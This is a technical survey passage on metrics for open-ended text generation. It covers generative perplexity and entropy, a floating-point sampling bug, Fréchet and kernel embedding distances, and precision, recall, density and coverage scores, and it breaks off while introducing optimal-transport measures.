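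*UNIFUSION* (2026) shows why it helps to use generative perplexity and entropy together. One diffusion model had a perplexity of 60.0 and an entropy of 5.01, and its sample was repetitive. Another had a perplexity of 494.5 and an entropy of 5.51, and its sample resembled noise. Judged by entropy alone, the second model would have seemed fine, since 5.51 is normal for real text.

### A rounding error that improved published scores

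The case for reporting entropy became much stronger in 2024. In published results, masked diffusion models, which start from blanked-out text, had achieved lower generative perplexity than ordinary language models when given enough passes. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, found that perplexity fell below 15 with about 50,000 passes, but an extreme sample from that setting consisted largely of the word "lane".

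They traced the problem to the way the programs chose tokens at random. For each candidate token with probability π, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1, computes

log π − log(−log u)

and picks the token with the highest result. An improbable token can win only with a u extremely close to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 that the program can draw is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which caps the random term at about 16.6. In 64-bit arithmetic the cap is about 36.7. The lower cap takes probability from unlikely tokens and gives it to likely ones, much as a lower temperature does. More passes make this worse, because each token then has a smaller chance of filling a blank on any one pass and depends more on extreme draws.

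Zheng and colleagues changed only the sampling code and generated eight texts with each version:

| Sampling | Unigram entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| 64-bit, with the 32-bit cap imposed | 5.12 | 28.64 |

The comparison used only eight texts, but the difference is fourfold, and imposing the cap alone reproduces the low scores. The masked diffusion models' reported advantage had come from the loss of variety. With accurate sampling, their perplexities were around 100, compared with below 40 for an ordinary language model with the same architecture.

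An entropy of 5.17 does not look abnormal compared with the usual range for real text. Pynadath and colleagues show more generally that small changes in temperature can reverse the ranking of diffusion models while every entropy stays plausible. They therefore recommend comparing whole curves of perplexity against entropy.

### What the pair of scores misses

Pynadath and colleagues justify pairing generative perplexity with unigram entropy by rewriting perplexity as exp[KL(P ‖ R) + H(P)], with both terms measured per token. If two generators have the same perplexity, the one with the higher H(P) must be closer to the scorer's distribution. But H(P) is the entropy of whole texts, so they explicitly assume that unigram entropy, their substitute for it, ranks generators in the same order.

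Unigram entropy can't literally replace the entropy term in the KL divergence. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a generative perplexity of 15.14 and a unigram entropy of 5.443 for real web text. The logarithm of 15.14 is 2.72, so subtracting the unigram entropy would give a KL divergence of −2.72 nats per token, and KL divergence can't be negative. Unigram entropy is far too high because it ignores how each word depends on the words before it.

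The assumption about ranking also fails, because unigram entropy looks inside one sample at a time. Jiang and colleagues built sets of 512 texts that no one would accept as good output and scored them:

| Set of texts | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real web texts | 15.14 | 5.443 |
| One real passage, copied 512 times | 6.43 | 5.735 |
| Different passages, each repeated within its text | 4.63 | 5.264 |
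| Texts stitched together from unrelated, easily predicted passages | 11.51 | 5.596 |
| A mixture of repetitive and randomly stitched texts | 11.32 | 5.437 |

The copied passage was chosen for its good scores, so a typical passage would score worse. Still, copies of it beat real text on both measures, even though the samples don't vary. The mixture has nearly the same entropy as real text because the repetitive texts have lower entropy and the stitched ones have higher entropy.

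Jiang and colleagues also prove that, for texts of equal length, a generator with only three different outputs can match any pair of average scores. Each text is a point in a plane, with its log-probability on one axis and its entropy on the other. The average of any set of points lies in a triangle whose corners are three of those points, so a generator that outputs those three texts in the right proportions has the same average. Collecting more samples doesn't help, since it only makes the estimates of the two averages more precise.

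Franca and Tong show that an untrained generator can score well on generative perplexity. Their Periodic-400 sampler lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, then repeats the list, so more than 600 of its 1,024 output tokens are copies. It had a generative perplexity of 19.6 and an entropy of 5.93, compared with 20.7 and 5.32 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model with 1.3 billion parameters. In theory, the best possible generator by this measure would always output the scorer's single most probable text, and it would score better than samples from the scorer itself.

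A trained model can fail in a similar way. Among the trained models that Franca and Tong compared on OpenWebText, the diffusion model CoBit-M had the lowest generative perplexity (19.3), and its entropy was normal (5.39). But its Self-BLEU was 0.545, compared with 0.050 for real text, and it came last among these models on the paper's measures of distance from real text. More passes lowered its perplexity and made its samples more alike.

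### Proposed replacements

Position-wise entropy is a simple addition, which Franca and Tong compute from the tokens that different samples have at the same position. It is zero when all samples are identical, so it detects Periodic-400. Their Mirror sampler fills the first half of a text with random common tokens and copies them into the second half. Position-wise entropy does not detect this copying, because the tokens at each position still vary freely across samples.

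Franca and Tong also propose Jeffreys coding divergence, which returns to scoring in both directions. They fit one text compressor to human text and another to generated text. They then encode held-out text of each kind with both compressors and measure how many more bits per byte the mismatched compressor uses than the matching one. Because the score is based on this difference, a generator doesn't score better merely because its text has low entropy. The compressors are also much simpler than a neural scorer.

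On this measure, where lower is better, Plaid scored 0.080 and Periodic-400 scored 3.972. But Mirror's random words scored 0.479, barely worse than CoBit-M's 0.456. The compressor predicts each byte from a limited stretch of preceding text, so the score probably depends little on whether a passage makes sense as a whole.

Jiang and colleagues replace probabilities with similarities between texts. Their Kernel Text Discrepancy represents each text by numbers taken from inside GPT-2-large and computes

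average similarity of two human texts + average similarity of two generated texts − 2 × average similarity of a human and a generated text

The expected value is zero when the two sets of representations have the same distribution. If a generator always outputs the same passage, the second term is at its maximum, so this collapse, which improves generative perplexity, worsens the score here.

Rare faults can still go undetected. If a fraction ε of the output is bad and the rest matches human text perfectly, the discrepancy is ε² times what it would be for the bad text alone. If one text in a hundred is bad, the discrepancy is a ten-thousandth of that value. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues also report duplicates, repetition and invalid outputs separately, and count how often particular kinds of text occur.

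## Fréchet distance between sentence embeddings

N-gram scores don't measure similarity in meaning, and language-model scores depend on how predictable the text is. A Fréchet distance avoids both problems by comparing embeddings. It summarises the embeddings of the human texts by their average and spread, does the same for the generated texts, and measures how far apart the two summaries are.

The method comes from image generation. In 2017 Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares real and generated images using the numbers that Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, computes from them. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) lists later versions for video and protein structures, which keep the formula and change only the embedding network. Cífka and colleagues made the first version for text in April 2018.

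### The procedure and the formula

An evaluator takes a set of human texts and a set of generated texts, usually of equal size, and passes every text through the same embedding network. Each text becomes a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. For each set the evaluator then computes the mean μ, which is the average point, and the covariance matrix Σ, a d × d table. The diagonal of the table holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. With r for the reference texts and g for the generated ones, the distance is

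FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2) )

The first term is the squared distance between the two average points. It is large when the generated texts are, on average, far from the human ones, for instance because they are about different subjects. The second term compares the spreads of the two sets. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power 1/2 means the matrix square root, which gives Σ_r Σ_g when multiplied by itself. If the coordinates are uncorrelated in both sets, the second term is the sum of (σ_r − σ_g)² over all coordinates, where σ is a coordinate's standard deviation.

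The second term also reflects correlations. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 in both sets. If they are uncorrelated in human text but have a correlation of 0.6 in the generated text, the distance is 0.21, even though all the means and variances match.

The formula is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the given means and covariances. The Wasserstein-2 distance treats a distribution as a pile of sand. Among all the ways of reshaping one pile into the other, it finds the one with the smallest average squared distance moved, and takes the square root of that average. For two Gaussians in one dimension, the best plan shifts and stretches the whole pile, moving a grain at x to μ_g + (σ_g/σ_r)(x − μ_r). The average squared movement is then

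(μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

which is the Fréchet distance for d = 1.

### Opposite faults with the same score

Suppose the reference has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 produces texts that are typical but too alike, and its distance is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. A generator with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 produces texts that are varied enough but shifted away from the reference, and its distance is also 0.5² = 0.25. A developer who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether to work on diversity or fidelity.

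The results of Cífka and colleagues probably include a case of this. The Fréchet distance was 0.656 for the fluent but probably collapsed variational autoencoder and 0.662 for the more varied but less fluent adversarial autoencoder.

Reporting the two terms separately would help in the one-dimensional example. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) labels them "mean shift" and "covariance mismatch". But the terms don't correspond neatly to fidelity and diversity. The invented generator A, which writes flawless news but no fiction, would raise both terms. If news lies at +1 and fiction at −1, human text has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Generator A has mean 1 and standard deviation 0, so each term contributes 1 to its distance of 2.

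### A score of zero for unlike distributions

Two different distributions can have a Fréchet distance of zero. For example, suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional, with half of the generated texts at −1 and half at +1, while the reference texts follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two distributions have the same mean and standard deviation, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero. Yet the reference texts are most common around 0, where the generator produces nothing. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the actual distributions, computed without fitting Gaussians, is 0.40.

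The distance is symmetric, so the roles of human and generated text can be swapped. If human text consists of news at −1 and fiction at +1, a generator whose texts mostly fall in between, and are neither proper news nor proper fiction, could also get a perfect score. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* calls any difference that leaves the mean and covariance roughly unchanged "invisible" to the measure.

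The Fréchet distance never exceeds the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the actual distributions of embeddings. A distance clearly above what chance would produce therefore shows that the distributions differ, whether or not they are Gaussian. A distance of zero shows only that their means and covariances agree.

How far sentence embeddings are from Gaussian depends on the network. Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Dialogue Systems with Distribution Distances*, applied the Shapiro–Wilk test of normality to each coordinate of the embeddings from BERT and its successor RoBERTa. On a scale where 1 indicates a normal distribution, the averages for six collections of dialogue were 0.57 to 0.67 for BERT and 0.68 to 0.73 for RoBERTa. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the Fréchet distance worked better with RoBERTa in their experiments because its embeddings are closer to Gaussian.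 This evidence is weak, because the results varied by about 0.4 between coordinates. Also, the joint distribution can be non-Gaussian even when each coordinate is normal.

### The text versions

Cífka and colleagues used InferSent, a network that reads a sentence in both directions and represents it by 4,096 numbers. They called their measure the Fréchet InferSent Distance, abbreviated FID like the image measure. Semeniuta and colleagues also relied mainly on InferSent, but left its name out of the measure's name because they expected better networks to appear. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose network from Google. Montahaei and colleagues used BERT, from which they took a summary vector whose size doesn't depend on the sentence's length.

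Xiang and colleagues adapt the distance to dialogue by joining each question to its reply and embedding the pair. Matching good replies to the wrong questions can change this distance, but it would not change a distance between the replies alone.

| Paper | Name of the measure | Embedding network | Formula in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cífka and colleagues | Fréchet InferSent Distance | InferSent | None |
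| Semeniuta and colleagues | Fréchet Distance | Mainly InferSent | As given above |
| de Masson d'Autume and colleagues | Fréchet Embedding Distance | Universal Sentence Encoder | None |
| Montahaei and colleagues | Fréchet BERT Distance | BERT | Square root of the whole |
| Xiang and colleagues | Fréchet Bert Distance | BERT or RoBERTa | Mean term not squared |

Later papers continued to use confusing names for these measures. *InitialGAN* (2022), which introduces another text GAN, reports the Fréchet Embedding Distance. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text in sensitive fields, calls its text measure the Fréchet Inception Distance, although Inception is an image network.

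The differences between the formulas matter more than the names. These are the scores that three invented generators would get against a reference with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Generator | Usual formula | Square root of the whole | Mean term not squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

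Taking the square root changes the scores but not their order. On COCO captions, Montahaei and colleagues report 1.971 for a maximum-likelihood model and 3.574 for RankGAN. Without the root, these would be 3.9 and 12.8, and the gap would look much wider.

Leaving the mean term unsquared can change how generators rank. The displaced generator (mean 0.5) is better than the one with standard deviation 0.4 under the usual formula, but worse when the mean term is unsquared. The balance between the terms then also depends on the scale of the embeddings, because multiplying every coordinate by 10 multiplies the covariance term by 100 but the mean term only by 10. The missing square may be a misprint in the paper by Xiang and colleagues, in which case their results would be unaffected, but anyone who programs the formula as printed will get a different measure.

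Even when the formula is the same, scores depend on the embedding network and the corpus. Semeniuta and colleagues had to multiply the distances from one of their other networks by 10 to plot them with the rest. With InferSent, their ordinary language model scored 0.273 on short descriptive sentences, while the one trained by Cífka and colleagues scored 0.627 on news summaries. Because the corpora differ, these two scores don't show which model was better.

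### Why real text doesn't score zero

The formula uses the true means and covariances, but an evaluator can only estimate them from samples. Two samples of the same human text have slightly different means and covariances by chance, and any difference adds to the distance because neither term can be negative. The computed score is therefore biased upward, meaning that it is too high on average.

A simple case shows how fast the bias grows. Draw two sets of n texts from the same Gaussian, with d uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1. The true distance is 0. If n is much larger than d, the expected score is about

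2d/n + d(d + 1)/(2n)

where the first part comes from the means and the second from the covariances. With 10,000 texts in each set, this is 0.0003 for a single coordinate but 0.525 for 100 coordinates. The covariance part grows with the square of the number of coordinates because that is how the number of entries in the matrix grows.

InferSent embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, so their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Cífka and colleagues estimated each matrix from 10,000 sentences, or 41 million numbers, which is only about five per entry. The Fréchet distance between real training sentences and real test sentences from the same corpus was 0.4193, two thirds of the language model's 0.627. Almost all of that 0.4193 is presumably sampling error.

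The bias also depends on the generator, so subtracting 0.4193 from every score would not quite remove it. If a generator always writes the same sentence, any sample gives its exact mean and covariance, and the only sampling error comes from the reference texts. A more varied generator adds sampling error of its own. The bias can therefore favour generators with too little variety, and with small samples it could reverse a close ranking.

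As with MS-Jaccard, papers should at least use sets of the same size for every generator and for a sample of real text. Using the same size across corpora isn't always convenient. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used 10,000 sentences for news but 7,869 for Wikipedia, because the Wikipedia validation set contained no more.

Some evaluations have used far fewer samples. The collections that Xiang and colleagues studied had between 60 and 150 samples each, while the standard version of BERT gives 768 numbers per text. With 150 samples, the estimated covariance matrix describes variation in at most 149 directions and has zero variance in the others. The distances can still rank systems usefully if the errors are similar for all of them, and in this study the rankings agreed fairly well with human ratings. But the distances are poor estimates of what an unlimited number of conversations would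 give.

### Sentence length and copied text

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tested whether the distance depends on sentence length. For each length, they computed the distance between 10,000 training sentences of exactly that length and 10,000 validation sentences of all lengths. The distance was somewhat larger for sentences much shorter or longer than average, although every sentence was real.

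This is partly appropriate, since a generator that writes only short sentences does miss some of what people write. But a limit on output length, or a rule about when to stop, could make one generator look worse than another for reasons unrelated to how well it writes. Their own GAN at first produced too few short and long sentences. They gave its discriminator explicit information about each word's position, which brought the sentence lengths closer to those of real text, and compared only models whose sentence lengths matched the data.

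Copying is a more serious problem. Semeniuta and colleagues point out that the Fréchet distance, like the language-model scores, fails to detect it. In the experiment by Cífka and colleagues, a generator that had memorised its training set would have scored about 0.4193, the same as the real training sentences and much better than any of the generators tested.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues checked for overfitting by computing the distance to both the training set and the validation set. A generator that had learned only the peculiarities of its training data should be closer to the training set. But one that copied at random from hundreds of thousands of training sentences would be almost equally close to both, because the two sets have nearly the same mean and covariance. Searching directly for copied text is more informative. They also looked up the training sentences nearest to some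 of their samples and counted the longest runs of words that samples shared with the training set. Their GAN's samples had fewer shared runs of five or more words than new human text did, which is good evidence that the GAN wasn't copying.

### Kernel distances

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the main way to address both the Gaussian assumption and the bias. It uses a function k(x, y), called the kernel, to measure the similarity of two embeddings x and y. The squared MMD compares the average similarities within each set with those across the two sets, and doesn't require means or covariances. The Kernel Text Discrepancy of Jiang and colleagues is based on this calculation.

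The estimate is unbiased if it leaves out comparisons of a text with itself. With a kernel that gives identical texts a similarity of 1, including these comparisons adds (1 − a)/n to the estimate for each set, where a is the average similarity of different texts in the set and n is the number of texts. An unbiased estimate still varies from sample to sample, and it can be slightly negative when the two distributions are close.

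What the distance can detect depends on the kernel. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) proposed the Kernel Inception Distance, KID, as an alternative to FID for images. It uses the same Inception features with the kernel (x·y/d + 1)³. In 2024 Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which takes its features from CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions, and uses the Gaussian kernel

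k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / (2σ²) )

Here σ, the bandwidth, determines how close two points must be to count as similar.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. KID can be zero for different distributions because its kernel compares only averages of products of up to three coordinates. In one dimension, these are the averages of x, x² and x³. The example with half the texts at −1 and half at +1 still scores zero, because these averages are 0, 1 and 0 for both distributions. The table gives the exact values for the earlier examples, using squared MMD and a bandwidth of 1.

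| Generator, against a reference with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Fréchet distance | MMD², KID's kernel | MMD², Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with mean 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.69 | 0.061 |
| Gaussian with mean 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.25 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| Half at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 |

The columns are on different scales, but their rankings can be compared. KID's kernel ranks the displaced generator last, while the Gaussian kernel ranks the one with too little spread last. A developer can't tell the kind of fault from either number, so MMD shares this weakness with the Fréchet distance.

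The bandwidth matters as much as the choice of kernel. With a very small bandwidth, hardly any two different texts count as similar, and with a very large one, MMD compares little more than the means. With a bandwidth of 10, the squared MMD in the last row of the table drops from 0.044 to less than 10⁻⁸, so in practice MMD with a Gaussian kernel would also fail to detect the difference.

The evidence from images favours the change. Jayasumana and colleagues compared a text-to-image model with a version that stopped before finishing its refinement steps. Human raters strongly preferred the images from the full model. CMMD also scored these images better, but FID scored those from the version that stopped early better. FID also depended heavily on the number of images, while CMMD was stable. Because CMMD replaces both the formula and the embedding network, these results alone do not show how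 much of its advantage over FID is due to the kernel.

### Kernel distances on text

*Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (Chan, Ni and colleagues, 2022) uses MMD and the Fréchet distance to compare BERT embeddings of the captions a model writes for an image with those of captions several people wrote for it. On COCO, with five human and ten generated captions for each image, the calculation took about 13 minutes with MMD and 39 minutes with the Fréchet distance. Five captions are far too few to estimate the covariance matrix that the Fréchet distance needs, since their embeddings can vary in at most four directions. For such small sets, Chan and colleagues preferred a method based on ranking the distances between captions, partly because it doesn't require estimating the distribution.

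More recent work has concentrated on how to represent each text. BERT and InferSent turn a text into a single vector, which may leave out how the text develops. Jiang and colleagues instead start from the 1,280 numbers that GPT-2-large computes for each token. They project these onto 128 random directions and record how the tokens are distributed along each direction, which gives 8,192 numbers per text. They then add GPT-2-large's representation of the last token, which depends on all the tokens before it. They use a Gaussian kernel and set its bandwidth to half the typical distance between real texts, measured on a separate set so that the bandwidth is the same for every generator.

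They also check for sampling error by scoring a second set of real texts of the same size as each generated set. To test whether a score is larger than chance would produce, an evaluator can pool the human and generated texts, randomly split the pool into two new sets many times, and count how often a random split scores at least as high as the original. If this rarely happens, the human and generated texts probably come from different distributions.

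Jiang and colleagues point out that a generator that avoided the poor writing in a web corpus would be further from the corpus but might please readers more. The Fréchet distance shares this drawback, and estimating the distance perfectly would not remove it.

*Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* computes a Gaussian-kernel MMD on embeddings from instruction-tuned models to detect faults such as contradictions and reversals of cause and effect. For comparison, it computes the same MMD on embeddings from MiniLM, a small general-purpose sentence encoder, so any difference in the results comes from the embeddings.

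Another way to avoid the Gaussian assumption is to compute the Wasserstein distance directly from the samples. This takes a lot of computation in many dimensions but little in one, where sorting both sets and pairing them in order is enough. Sliced Wasserstein distances therefore project the points onto many lines and average the one-dimensional results. Kornhardt and colleagues use a "double sliced" version called SOL. It represents each text by the set of a fixed network's internal states, one for each token, and compares the distributions of these sets. They prove that if the network never gives two different texts the same states, SOL is zero only for identical distributions of texts.

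Franca and Tong computed both a Fréchet BERT distance and an MMD for current diffusion models, from 1,024 texts each. These are some of their results on OpenWebText, with lower values better:

| Source of the texts | Fréchet distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| RePlaid (diffusion model) | 368.8 | 0.033 |
| Ordinary language model | 372.2 | 0.047 |
| LangFlow (diffusion model) | 371.9 | 0.098 |
| Plaid (diffusion model) | 396.9 | 0.112 |
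| CoBit-M (diffusion model) | 716.3 | 0.341 |
| Mirror (random words, then a copy of them) | 707.7 | 0.214 |
| Periodic-400 (the same word list every time) | 2227.6 | 0.841 |

The real texts have a Fréchet distance of exactly 0.0, which suggests that Franca and Tong compared the reference set with itself. The best models have distances of about 370, and comparing the reference set with a different set of real texts would have shown how much of that is sampling error. With only 1,024 texts, sampling error could be a large part of it. The Fréchet distances for RePlaid and LangFlow differ by less than 1%, while their MMD values differ by a factor of three.

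Periodic-400 is far worse than everything else on both distances, which was not the case with generative perplexity. But Mirror's random words also score better than CoBit-M, slightly on one distance and clearly on the other, even though CoBit-M is a trained model. CoBit-M's samples are very similar to one another.

The two distances disagree more on LM1B, a corpus of short news passages. The diffusion model Duo had the best Fréchet distance of the trained models, 82.9, and an MMD of 0.484. LangFlow had a Fréchet distance of 358.0 but the best MMD, 0.368. Mirror's MMD was 0.407, so by this measure its random words were closer to real news than Duo's text.

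Such results probably come more from the embeddings than from the formulas. Franca and Tong report that, with the same embedding network, the Fréchet distance, MMD and two other measures ranked the models almost identically. Changing the network moved one diffusion model, ELF-M, from second place to ninth. No distance can detect a difference between texts that the embedding has discarded, so a kernel distance such as MMD avoids the errors of the Gaussian fit but not those of the network.

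## Separate scores for fidelity and diversity: precision, recall and optimal transport

A Fréchet distance or an MMD can show that generated text differs from human text, but not whether the generator lacks fidelity or diversity. Precision and recall are meant to measure them separately. The terms come from information retrieval, where precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that are retrieved. For a text generator, precision is roughly the share of its output that people might have written, and recall is the share of human text that the generator might have written.

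### Precision and recall for distributions

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, defined the two scores for probability distributions. They split the generator's distribution P and the distribution of human text Q into a shared part μ and a remainder:

P = α · μ + (1 − α) · ν_P

Q = β · μ + (1 − β) · ν_Q

Here μ, ν_P and ν_Q are distributions over texts. The remainder ν_P is output that people would write less often or not at all, and ν_Q is human writing that the generator misses. If such a split exists, the generator has precision α at recall β.

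The invented generator A writes flawless news but no fiction, so the shared part is news. News makes up all of A's output and half of human text, so A has precision 1 at recall 0.5. Generator B writes both news and fiction but garbles 99 texts in 100. Its shared part covers all of human text but makes up only 1% of B's output, so B has precision 0.01 at recall 1.

Often there are many ways to choose μ. If a generator writes too much news and too little fiction, the surplus of news counts against its precision and the shortage of fiction against its recall, and it isn't obvious how to divide the blame. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore compute a whole curve, with one pair of values for each positive number λ:

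α(λ) = Σ min( λ · Q(x), P(x) )

β(λ) = α(λ) / λ

Precision is highest on the curve when λ is large, which allows overproduction, and recall is highest when λ is small, which allows underproduction. At λ = 1, precision and recall are equal. Their shared value, 0.5 for A and 0.01 for B, is the score of the ideal classifier that Hashimoto and colleagues describe.

Suppose A now writes one ordinary story in every hundred texts. Its highest precision and highest recall are both 1, although it still hardly ever writes fiction. The curve shows the shortage, because precision stays at 1 only up to a recall of 0.505, and recall reaches 1 only where precision has fallen to 0.02.

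The ends of the curve do not show the shortage because they depend only on the support of each distribution, the set of texts with a probability above zero. The highest precision is the probability that a generated text lies in the support of Q, and the highest recall is the probability that a human text lies in the support of P. Temperature changes the probabilities of texts but not the support, so in theory it leaves both values unchanged, as Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*.

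To estimate the curve from samples, Sajjadi and colleagues embed real and generated items, pool them, and sort them into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They then apply the formulas to the shares of real and generated items in each cluster. Most of their tests used images, but one used sentences on five topics from MultiNLI, a collection of English sentence pairs. Recall rose as the evaluated set covered more topics.

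### The nearest-neighbour estimate

The cluster method can underestimate precision when a generator packs many similar samples into a small region, because the clusters there may contain hardly any real items even if every sample is realistic. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) suspect that this effect explains a failure they report in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. They tested truncation, which restricts an image generator to its more typical outputs, much as a low temperature does for text. Stronger truncation should raise precision and lower recall, but with the cluster method both fell.

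Their own method estimates the two ends of the curve without clusters:

1. Embed equal numbers of real and generated items.
2. Draw a sphere around each real item, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest real neighbour.
3. Precision is the share of generated items that lie inside at least one of these spheres.
4. Draw spheres around the generated items in the same way. Recall is the share of real items that lie inside at least one of them.

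The spheres together approximate the support. They are small where items are dense and large where items are sparse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used k = 3 with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images. A larger k widens the spheres and raises both scores.

They compared several versions of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces. One version produced varied faces, nearly all of them visibly flawed, and another produced good faces with less variety. FID was almost the same for both, but precision was much lower for the flawed faces.

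### Outliers, density and coverage

A single unusual text in the reference corpus can inflate precision. Suppose embeddings are one-dimensional and five human texts lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. The text at 10 might be a page of computer code in a news corpus. With k = 2, the spheres around the other four texts have a radius of 1 or 2, but the sphere around the outlier has a radius of 8, because its second-nearest neighbour is at 2. A generator that writes only texts between 13 and 17, where there are no human texts, has a precision of 1.

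Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two replacements. Density counts how many spheres contain each generated text:

density = (1 / (k · M)) · Σ (number of human texts' spheres that contain the generated text)

The sum runs over all M generated texts. A text that lies only in the outlier's sphere now contributes 1/k instead of 1. Coverage, which replaces recall, is the share of human texts whose sphere contains at least one generated text. Coverage uses spheres around the human texts because a corpus usually has fewer outliers than a generator's output.

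The table gives all four scores for three generators, with the human texts at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 and k = 2.

| Positions of the generated texts | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 9 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −30, −20, 20, 30, 40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, density reduces the outlier's effect but doesn't remove it. In the third row, the generated texts are so scattered that the sphere around −20 contains every human text. Recall is therefore perfect, even though no generated text is near a human one and coverage is 0. The first row shows a drawback of density, which can exceed 1 because a text in a crowded region lies inside many spheres.

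Naeem and colleagues also worked out the scores to expect from a perfect generator, one whose samples come from the same distribution as the real data. Its expected density is exactly 1. Its expected coverage depends only on k and the numbers of samples, and approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ for large samples of equal size. They chose k = 5 and 10,000 samples of each kind, which gives an expected coverage of 0.969. There is no simple formula for expected precision or recall. In a test with two identical 64-dimensional Gaussian distributions, density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97, but precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, so a precision of 0.7 may be the best a generator can achieve.

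Recall can also stay high when very few generated samples fall in some parts of the real distribution. In another test, the real data had ten clusters, and Naeem and colleagues gradually moved the generated samples into one of them. Coverage fell steadily, but recall hardly changed until that cluster held 90% of the generated samples. This is probably because the few samples left in the other clusters are far apart, so their spheres grow and still contain most of the real data there.

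We can apply their formula to the version of generator A that writes one story in every hundred texts. Suppose there are 10,000 human texts, half of them stories, and 10,000 generated texts, 100 of them stories. If the embedding separates news and fiction well, about 9% of the human stories and nearly all of the human news texts have a generated text in their sphere. Coverage is then about 0.545, far below the 0.969 of a perfect generator.

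### Precision and recall of large language models

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) applied the nearest-neighbour scores to large language models in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. They took each text's embedding from the last layer of GPT-2-large and used principal component analysis to reduce the number of coordinates while keeping 90% of the variance. With k = 4, both scores levelled off at about 3,000 texts, so they used 4,000 generated and 4,000 human texts.

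The first check of the scores used news articles sorted by topic. The reference set contained world news and sport. One test set contained only world news, so it lacked diversity. The other contained business and science articles as well as world news and sport, so half of it was off topic. Precision and recall distinguished these two faults. MAUVE, which condenses a similar trade-off curve into one number, was almost the same for both test sets.

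The main comparison covered Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, two Pythia models and several instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning is further training on requests and suitable answers, and developers often follow it with training on human preferences. Each model continued web texts from their first ten words. The instruction-tuned models had higher precision and lower recall than the models they were built from, but the two groups' MAUVE scores did not clearly differ. Larger models had higher recall.

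Sampling settings are unlikely to explain the effect of tuning, because Le Bronnec and colleagues used the same settings for the tuned and untuned models in each family. However, the tuned models' prompts included an added instruction to continue the text. Comparisons between families are less reliable because, for example, the Llama-2 models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the Pythia models at 1.0.

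In a second task, the models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies after seeing examples in the prompt. More examples raised the precision of both the tuned and untuned models. They also raised the tuned models' recall considerably, but it leveled off below that of the untuned models. Prompting with more examples can therefore recover some of the variety missing from tuned models.

The same scores can compare two models without any human text. On 50 creative prompts, the tuned version of Mistral 7B had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83 with the largest Llama-2 chat model as the reference. Nearly all of Mistral's texts resembled something from Llama-2, but about a sixth of Llama-2's texts had no counterpart in Mistral's output.

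There is little evidence that the scores match readers' judgements. Le Bronnec and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate the biographies in place of human readers. Precision correlated with its ratings of quality, and recall with its ratings of variety. But they left the tuned models out of the quality comparison because GPT-3.5 had given them uniformly high ratings, so this check provides little evidence about the models with the highest reported precision.

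The scores also depend on the embedding network. Precision scores computed with GPT-2-large embeddings correlated at 0.98 with those from OPT-1.3B, another model trained to predict the next word, but only at 0.70 with those from BART, a different type of model. Drawing a new sample of human reference texts changed precision by about 0.024 (one standard deviation), while drawing new generated texts changed it by only 0.005. Le Bronnec and colleagues therefore recommend using the same reference texts for all models.

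### Fidelity and diversity from optimal transport

A sphere gives a yes-or-no answer, so a text just outside it counts the same as one far away. Wang and colleagues use distances instead. Their two scores depend on three quantities:

n = the average distance from a generated text to the nearest reference text

W₁ = the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets

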